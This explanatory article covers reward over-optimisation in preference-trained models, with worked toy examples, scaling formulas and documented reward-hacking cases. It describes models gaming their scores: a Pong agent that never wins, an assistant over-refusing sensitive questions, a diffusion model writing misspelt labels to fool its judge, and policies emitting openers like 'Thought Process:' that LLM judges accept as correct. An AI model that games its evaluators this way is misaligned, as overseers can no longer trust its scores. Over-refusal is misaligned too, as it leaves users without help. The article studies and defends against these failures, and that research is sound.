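# Reward Over-optimisation: How Models Trained on Learned Preferences Come to Abandon the Goal

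## What is a learned preference objective, and what does it mean to over-optimise one?

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict the text of books and web pages. It can then continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant, and a second phase, called post-training, turns it into a useful one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into imitation of good example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

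Many of the qualities people want from an answer, such as the faithfulness of a summary or the clarity of an explanation, can't be measured with a formula, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers therefore collect these choices, fit a numerical score to them, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. Light training against this score tends to improve the model. But the score only approximates what people want, so heavy training can produce answers that score very well and have little or no value, which researchers call over-optimisation.

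In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is a *policy*, a probability distribution π over the possible responses to a prompt. The *reference policy*, π₀, is the model before optimisation. Training maximises the *proxy reward*, which is the learned score. The *gold reward* is the measure that represents the true goal in an experiment, and training never optimises it.

A real model can give more responses than anyone could list, so a toy case helps. Suppose that a prompt admits only three:

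| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B, a half-right answer | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| C, an empty phrase | 0.01 | 3 | −1 |

The proxy is right about A and B and badly wrong about C, which the reference policy produces 1% of the time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a real error of this kind, in which a scoring model had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy settled into apologising, and the training run collapsed. In the toy example, the error makes little difference to the average scores before any optimisation. The mean proxy reward is 0.50 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.53, and the mean gold reward is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49.

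### From choices to a score

A learned preference objective is trained on *preference pairs*: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labels of this kind are noisy. Even the researchers on that project agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons that more than one of them labelled. Because people do not always choose the same response, a score learned from such data has to predict how often they will choose each one.

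The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y) and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In the toy case, the proxy therefore predicts that people would choose the empty phrase C over the full answer A 88% of the time, while the gold reward, on the same scale, implies 12%.

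A *reward model* is a neural network that computes r. Developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the network to maximise the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. A pair contributes log 0.73 = −0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and −1.31 if it scores 1 lower, so the average rises as chosen responses score higher relative to rejected ones.

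Since the formula contains only a difference, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that pairwise choices can therefore identify differences between scores but never their absolute level. Anyone who wants to compare a proxy with a gold reward must first put them on a common scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people as the gold standard and trained smaller proxies on its labels. They shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and also rescaled them. The *proxy–gold gap* is the amount by which the proxy exceeds the gold reward after these adjustments.

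A learned preference objective can be a reward model's score or the verdict of a language model that acts as judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and computes its training loss directly on the preference pairs. Replacing human labellers with an AI judge makes labels cheap, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score then fails to reflect whatever the judge overlooks.

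### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, training looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[r] − λ · KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the mean proxy reward of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, as measured by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the sum over responses of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy gives high probability to responses that were rare under the reference. The penalty weight λ, which many papers write as β, is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat of divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined a reward model with such a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a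 single kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solving the equation for r gives r = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best available policy is π* itself.

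For the toy case at λ = 1, the recipe is to multiply each reference probability by e raised to the proxy reward:

- A: 0.50 × e¹ = 1.359
- B: 0.49 × e⁰ = 0.490
- C: 0.01 × e³ = 0.201

The total, Z, is 2.050. Dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.663, 0.239 and 0.098. The mean proxy reward is then 0.663 + 3 × 0.098 = 0.96, and the mean gold reward is 0.663 − 0.098 = 0.57 after rounding. Other values of λ follow in the same way:

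| Penalty weight λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.92 | −0.04 | 1.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 2.97 | −0.97 | 4.45 |

As λ falls, the empty phrase, C, quickly becomes more common than A. The ratio of C to A under the optimal policy is 0.02 · e^(2/λ), so each halving of λ squares the exponential factor. C overtakes A at a λ of about 0.51 and is about sixty times as common at 0.25.

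Training only approximates this optimum, because computing Z would mean scoring every possible text. Developers instead use algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the model in small steps.

### Choosing the best of n

A system can also optimise for the proxy reward without changing the model. In *best-of-n* sampling, it draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. In the toy case, it returns C if C appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It returns B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise it returns A. The mean gold reward rises to its maximum of 0.87 at n = 5. At n = 100, the system returns C 63% of the time and the mean gold reward is −0.27.

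The peak of 0.87 is well above 0.59, the most the KL-regularised optimum reaches at any λ. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so C's wide lead over A counts for no more than a narrow one would. How much this helps depends on the numbers. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) worked through a similar case with five responses and rewards between 0 and 1. There, true reward peaked at 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.67 for the regularised optimum before both declined.

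To compare best-of-n with training, researchers need to know how far it moves the distribution of responses. The standard expression for its KL divergence from the reference policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 3.62 nats for n = 100. Many papers treated this as an equality until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when every individual response is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat one, a reasonable picture of long texts. It is loose when a few responses carry most of the probability. In the toy case the true divergence at n = 100 is 2.52 nats. It can never pass log 100 = 4.61, the value for a system that always returns C, whereas the formula grows without limit.

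### Goodhart's law and the point of over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in the context of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The version people now quote is broader and dates from the 1990s: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The same problem can arise with a reward model. The proxy reward correlates with the gold reward across the responses the reference policy usually gives, but optimisation changes which responses those are, so the correlation may not hold. Researchers have since sorted Goodhart effects into several kinds by what causes the breakdown.

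Over-optimisation is the stage at which gold reward falls as proxy reward keeps rising. In the toy case it begins once λ falls below about 1.36, where the mean gold reward peaks at 0.59. A policy trained at λ = 1 is therefore already over-optimised, although its gold reward of 0.57 is still higher than the untrained model's 0.49. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the turning point the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. For real models the threshold has to be measured, and Gao and colleagues fitted curves to such measurements.

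Goodhart's law is an adage and does not always hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, presents it as a useful warning and explicitly not as a theorem about every reward model. Wahi gives a simple exception. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant, every score is wrong, but no amount of optimisation does harm because the proxy still ranks responses perfectly. The harm depends on which responses the proxy overrates and whether optimisation makes them more common. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, strengthening best-of-n selection either moves the expected true reward steadily in one direction or makes it reverse direction exactly once. The true reward can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

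True reward can decline from the start, even when the policy barely moves. Wahi's calculation includes a second proxy whose largest error falls on the response that the reference policy already gives half the time, and there both best-of-n and the regularised optimum lose true reward from the outset. Lambert's definition in *Over Optimization*, in which the true objective must "get better, then get worse", does not quite cover this case. The definition in terms of a falling gold reward does, and it is more useful because a decline is no better for the user when no improvement came before it.

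*Reward hacking* is the wider term for scoring well by any unintended means. It includes cases where the reward does not involve preferences, such as a coding system that rewrites the tests it should pass. Wang and colleagues list several related terms from the literature, including reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering.

### How it differs from overfitting

Stiennon and colleagues found that human ratings of their summaries rose and then fell as they optimised more strongly against an early reward model, and wrote that the process "eventually overfits". The term can be confusing, because over-optimisation differs from overfitting in the usual sense. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind, so testing it on new examples reveals the problem. Testing an over-optimised policy on new prompts does not reveal the problem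 if the same reward model scores the answers. A policy that has learned to get a high score with an empty phrase will get that score on the new prompts too.

Checking the reward model on new preference pairs may not help either. Suppose evaluators draw pairs of different responses from the toy reference policy and count how often the proxy puts them in the same order as the gold reward. The proxy correctly orders every pair of A and B, which make up about 96% of the total, and misorders only the 4% that include C, so its accuracy looks excellent. If the evaluators draw the pairs from the policy at λ = 0.25 instead, nearly every pair includes C, and the same reward model's accuracy drops below one in a thousand. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on the distribution behind the preference data does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that optimisation creates.

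Lambert distinguishes overfitting, which involves one task and two sets of data, from over-optimisation, which involves a metric that was never quite right. This is broadly correct, but the distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the metric is itself a trained model and its mistake about C is a failure to generalise to text that the preference data hardly contained. In ordinary overfitting, though, the new examples don't depend on the model's errors, whereas during optimisation the policy generates them and training steers it towards the ones that the reward model overrates.

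### Lagging, falling and giving up the task

The gap between proxy and gold reward can grow without over-optimisation. Between the reference policy and λ = 1.36, the toy policy gains 0.28 in proxy reward and 0.10 in gold reward, so it still improves, though by less than the proxy indicates. Sometimes the proxy rises while performance on the goal stays the same. Wahi reports a production system in which a change to the prompt raised the rate at which a judge model approved the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is reward hacking and wasted effort, but by this measure the system's work got no worse.

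The toy policy loses gold reward when λ is below 1.36. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define the strong case more strictly, requiring the expected value of the goal to fall to its minimum as the proxy approaches its maximum. They add a benign case, in which the proxy gradually stops carrying information about the goal but the goal keeps rising to its maximum. The toy example is strong in their sense because, as λ shrinks towards zero, the policy gives C every time and the gold reward tends to −1, the lowest possible value.

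A policy can lose gold reward without abandoning the goal. Its answers may become longer and vaguer, for instance, while every response remains an attempt at the task. C is a *goal-abandoning shortcut*, a response that scores well on the learned objective without attempting the task the objective stands for. Mean gold reward is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of failure. At λ = 0.5, the policy gives the full answer 45% of the time and the empty phrase 49% of the time, and its mean gold reward is −0.04. A policy that always gave the half-right answer B would average 0, which is almost the same, so an evaluator would have to read the responses to tell the policies apart.

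## What does it look like when a model satisfies the score and gives up the task?

### A Pong player that did not try to win

In the video game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and each scores a point when the other misses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used Pong and six other Atari games to test whether an agent could learn to play without seeing the score. The agent learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward predictor, a forerunner of today's reward models, to these comparisons, then trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward.

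Normally, new comparisons arrived throughout training, so the predictor kept learning from clips of the agent's current play. With 3,300 comparisons, the agent matched or came close to one trained on the real score. The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over.

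Bad labels cannot explain this, because in these tests a program compared the clips and preferred whichever had the higher game score. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the agent's play. As the agent improves, it reaches situations missing from the early clips, and the predictor has captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the early clips probably show many lost points and few won ones, because a beginner misses almost every ball and hardly ever wins a point. A predictor fitted to them would learn to penalise misses but learn very little about the value of a winning shot. The researchers wanted it to reward points won minus points lost, but in effect it rewarded not losing points.

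Christiano and colleagues could spot the problem because Pong has a true score, which they had hidden from the agent, and because anyone watching the video could see that the rally never ended. The agent's true score had probably improved during training, since an untrained player loses nearly every point and an endless rally loses none. A researcher who checked only that the score had risen would have missed that the agent wasn't winning any points. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

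### The same cautious reply to every sensitive question

A chat assistant has no hidden game score, so a similar failure is harder to pin down. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe one from the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted an assistant that would help people without helping them do harm, and they collected separate preference pairs for the two aims. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

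Early in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This greatly limited the models' usefulness.

This is partly because harmlessness is easy to achieve. A model can probably score very well on a harmful request by replying that it can't answer. It only has to recognise that the request is harmful, whereas a helpful reply takes different knowledge for every question.

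The way workers labelled the data made things worse, because they picked the more harmful of two replies. If a user asked how to rob a bank, the worker would pick a detailed plan over vague tips, and the reward model would learn that vague tips were better. The conversation then continued from the more harmful reply, so later pairs also tended to set a bad reply against a worse one. A really good reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator", and they write that beyond the first turn of a conversation their models never learned what such a reply might be like. The reward model learned which replies to mark down but got almost no guidance on which to score highest, so a flat refusal could score as well as any other reply.

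The researchers found the fault by tracking the reward model's scores separately for the two kinds of prompt. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the policy's replies scored at the upper extreme of the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On requests for help, the scores stayed well within the usual range. Averaging the scores over all prompts would have hidden this difference. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness while probably still under-optimising for helpfulness.

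In another experiment, Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on harmlessness comparisons, and the models did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find more helpful. Training an assistant on such a score would have rewarded it for being unhelpful. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy could do little to prevent this. They set λ to 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to people preferring one reply over the other 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

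To fix this, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This partly worked, though later models still showed some of the same behaviour. They also planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers would choose the best available reply. In early attempts, though, some workers found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply while also trying to provoke harmful ones, and they often made mistakes.

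### Training against over-refusal

Researchers call the tendency to turn down harmless requests *over-refusal*. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process can trigger it because it is worded like a dangerous request. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that this often doesn't help them tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and used an automated moderation tool to score the reasoning and the answers. The reasoning mostly avoided harmful content, and where it didn't, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar describe such reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway.

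The remedy rewards the reasoning and the answer for opposite things. On harmful prompts, the model earns up to 0.3 for reasoning that explores how one might comply, and up to 1 for an answer that the moderation tool considers safe. The idea is that a model that has thought through the dangerous reading of a prompt can better judge whether that reading applies.

None of this stops a model from refusing everything, because a bare refusal still earns the full reward for a safe answer. To keep training from collapsing into refusals, Kim and Kumar use a third reward that measures helpfulness on harmless prompts by averaging a reward model's score with a judge model's. This is much the same fix that Bai and colleagues used, since it puts weight back on helpfulness, which the safety score ignores.

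In the first version of the method, Kim and Kumar added the rewards together and credited the total to the whole output. The model's reasoning then became more and more harmful, and the change spread to ordinary tasks, where its answers became less helpful. Training became stable when they credited each reward only to the part of the text that had earned it. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, achieved the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its class and size. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the closest earlier method.

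This is progress on *when* to refuse. In the example Kim and Kumar give, the model reasons through a blackmail request, changes course, and answers with an apology and a one-line refusal. It still doesn't try to talk the user out of the blackmail, as a hostage negotiator would.

### Numbers written on pictures

Image models can take shortcuts too. *Diffusion models* produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fine-tuned one against several rewards. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the reward came from LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text as input. The researchers wanted the reward to be high when the picture showed the right number.

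LLaVA also responds to writing inside an image, and the diffusion model came to exploit this. One of its pictures shows eight turtles instead of the requested six, under the lettering "sixx ttutttas", which was close enough to "six turtles" to pass LLaVA's check. Researchers already knew that words placed in a picture can override what the picture shows when a model reads it, and called this a *typographic attack*. Here nobody planned the attack, and the diffusion model learned it in training because it raised the reward.

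A person can see at a glance what is wrong with the turtle picture, but someone who saw only the reward might have concluded that the model had learned to count. According to the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the model eventually destroyed all meaningful image content on every objective. Two of these objectives rewarded images only for being easy or hard to compress, so this kind of collapse can happen without a learned judge.

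### Empty openers that a judge marks as correct

LLaVA had to assess each picture without a correct one to compare it with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a judge can be fooled even when it has the right answer. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions from a large set of instructions. A bigger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with the smaller model's response and a reference answer, and replied YES or NO. A YES earned a reward of 1 and a NO earned 0.

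During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the KL divergence rose sharply. When the researchers tried the trained model on 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". Another 3% read "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct. The researchers had intended to reward answers that agreed with the reference, but the judge also rewarded phrases that might begin a worked solution. The reward looked excellent, but the length of the responses and the divergence revealed the failure.

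Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten fixed responses that contain no answer. Some were phrases such as "Thought process:" or the word "Solution" in several languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. Each response was tested on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. Because none of the ten can be correct, every YES is a false positive. The averages below cover all ten responses and all five sets, and the last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

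| Judge | Type | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | General | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | General | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained for grading | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Trained for grading | 9.7% | 87.0% |
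| o1 | General | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Trained for grading | 1.1% | 11.5% |

These judges are all older than the best models of late 2026, so their exact rates are now less useful than how the rates varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on a general set covering many subjects, but 28.2% on problems from a mathematics competition. By contrast, o1 accepted only 0.4% on the competition problems, but 17.6% on primary-school arithmetic. A developer who had tested either judge only on a subject where it did well would have thought it safe. The general-purpose judges made these errors even though their prompt told them to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

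Bigger judges were not reliably better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) had the fewest false positives, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with people's barely better than chance. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had few false positives and agreed well with people, but false positives rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself, matches its own solution to the reference answer and outputs YES without properly considering the response. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, so the explanation is at best partial.

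Asking the same judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts cut its error rate on the multi-subject set from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised it to 95.5% on primary-school arithmetic.

Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically say only that the solver needs to find some quantity. They labelled all of these sentences NO, added them to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the result. The smaller one, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and never more than 2.9%. The larger one averaged 0.8%. The ten test responses did not appear in the added data, so the models had learned something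 more general than a list of phrases to reject.

On 500 ordinary answers, Master-RM-7B and GPT-4o agreed equally well with human graders. Both scored 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so Master-RM-7B had not simply become stricter about everything.

Most of the improvement, however, came with ordinary training in grading. Multi-sub RM starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model and uses the same 160,000 examples without the additional 20,000, and its average was already down to 1.1%, from 12.6% for the untuned model (which also used a different prompt). The truncated answers mainly removed the remaining errors on open-ended reasoning questions, where Multi-sub RM still accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time.

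It is also less clear how the repaired judges would hold up during training, because a policy that keeps searching for new phrases is a harder test than a fixed list. New phrases are not hard to find. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short text entries for phrases similar to those they already had, and one result, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the primary-school arithmetic problems. They note that their data cover the openings of solutions, and that phrases from the end, where a model typically checks its work, might have a similar effect.

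### A reward model that favoured apologies

The reward model behind the apologising policy in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* came to favour apologies by accident, which can happen even without bad labels. The Bradley–Terry loss raises the score of whatever is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Apologies often come with polite refusals and with corrections of earlier mistakes, and people may well prefer both to the alternatives. A reward model could then learn to score the apology itself highly. This explanation is a guess, and the case is weaker evidence than the others because the paper presents it as a single illustration.

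The researchers also compared hacked and normal outputs more systematically. For 100 test prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight that did not, then compared their activations inside a language model. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. A monitor might be able to use this difference as a warning. Some of the difference may be trivial, though, because texts as unlike as a page of apologies and a real answer would produce different activations in any case.

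### Three ways of giving up, and how they differ from padding

Several of these models learned to score well by avoiding risk. Bai and colleagues' assistant did this, as do models that over-refuse and probably the apologising policy. This happens when a score penalises faults more reliably than it rewards merit, because a reply that attempts nothing has few faults. The telltale sign is nearly identical replies to very different prompts.

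The empty openers and the lettering above the turtles imitate the form of a correct answer. The judge has learned to recognise features that usually accompany a good response, which works as long as the responses are ordinary. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on ordinary answers, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. In all these cases, a person who looked at the output would have noticed the failure. Flattery and the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball are different problems, because those outputs fooled the people comparing them.

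The Pong agent satisfied one part of the goal at the expense of the rest. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which a simulated robot arm was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned reward model scored each attempt from camera images. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. The learned reward model was good at telling successes from failures overall, but it scored a successful attempt above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, so it was mostly rewarding the robot for opening any drawer. The problem carried over to a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer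 failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. As in Pong, the usual check would have missed the problem, because the success rate went up.

The groups overlap. A model that refuses everything could equally count as satisfying harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and a robot that opens the wrong drawer makes the right movements, so it has the form of success.

Padding and heavy formatting are milder failures, because the response usually still contains an answer. Reward models often favour long answers, bullet points or emojis, and policies learn to supply them. In the dialogue experiments of *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, ordinary reinforcement learning made one model's answers 43% longer. A judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed baseline 15.8% of the time before this training and 26.0% after. With a correction for length, the rate still rose from 15.5% to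 21.9%, so the answers had also improved.

A rough way to tell padding from a shortcut that abandons the goal is to remove whatever earned the score and look at what is left. A padded summary is still a summary without its filler and bullet points. The turtle picture without its lettering still shows the wrong number of turtles, and the response without "Thought Process:" is blank.

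## How much optimisation is too much?

No single limit on optimisation suits every system, because the point at which gold reward starts to fall depends on the reward model, the preference data behind it, and whether the system trains the policy or only selects among its samples. Gao and colleagues measured that point for a wide range of reward models and found that a formula with two fitted coefficients describes both the rise and the fall in gold reward.

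### Replacing people with a large reward model

Measuring such a curve with human raters would be expensive. A policy changes only slightly from one stage of optimisation to the next, so raters would have to make many comparisons to detect each change. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions.

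A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons without the disagreement that human labellers would have added. They trained proxies on 90,000 of these and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers dropped two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

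They then optimised against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning (PPO), and scored the results with the gold model. On their scale, the starting policy averages zero and one unit is a standard deviation of gold reward. They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the policy's probabilities, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance.

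### One formula for selection and another for training

For best-of-n, the gold reward R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ by method and reward model. Roughly, α is how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the gains shrink. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, λ. Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart effect.

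The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted new gold scores well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is the best evidence for the formula, because a formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves after the fact. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from short distances to longer ones, but this was an easier test because the researchers had already seen the longer runs when they chose it.

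The reinforcement learning formula can't be exactly right near the start, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had exponents close to zero, where a power behaves almost like a logarithm, so the extra coefficient added little. They chose the final form because it fitted the data and did not derive it from a theory of reward models.

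The proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with d, but none of the formulas tested predicted it well at longer distances. So the formulas can estimate how good a policy will be, but are less useful for estimating how misleading its score will be.

### Finding the peak

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd² and the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

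d* = α/(2β), where R* = α²/(4β).

The score peaks at d = α/2β, which a caption in Gao and colleagues' appendix mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself. The gain disappears at d = α/β, twice that distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

| Samples, n | KL (nats) | Distance, d | Gold reward |
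|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first 100 samples bring 94% of the gain available at the peak. Going from the peak, at 1,400 samples, to 60,000 takes 43 times as much computing and lowers gold reward by 7%. The net gain doesn't fall to zero until d = 5, where the KL divergence is 25 nats, and reaching that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With a reward model this good, excessive best-of-n mainly wastes computing, but with a worse one it is dangerous. If β is 0.5, gold reward peaks at only six samples, and the gain is gone by about 150.

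The table also shows why the run to 60,000 samples mattered. With these coefficients, an experiment that stopped at n = 1,000 would not show any fall in gold reward.

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d and the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Gold reward peaks at the distance d* where log d* = α/β − 1, so its peak value is R* = d*(α − α + β) = βd*. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With invented coefficients of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence from the reference policy is 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

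Because α/β appears in an exponent, the position of this peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering β by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35. A developer with a slightly wrong estimate of β would therefore stop in the wrong place, but the curve is fairly flat near the top. Stopping at 20 nats when the peak is at 35 would lose only about 3% of the gold reward.

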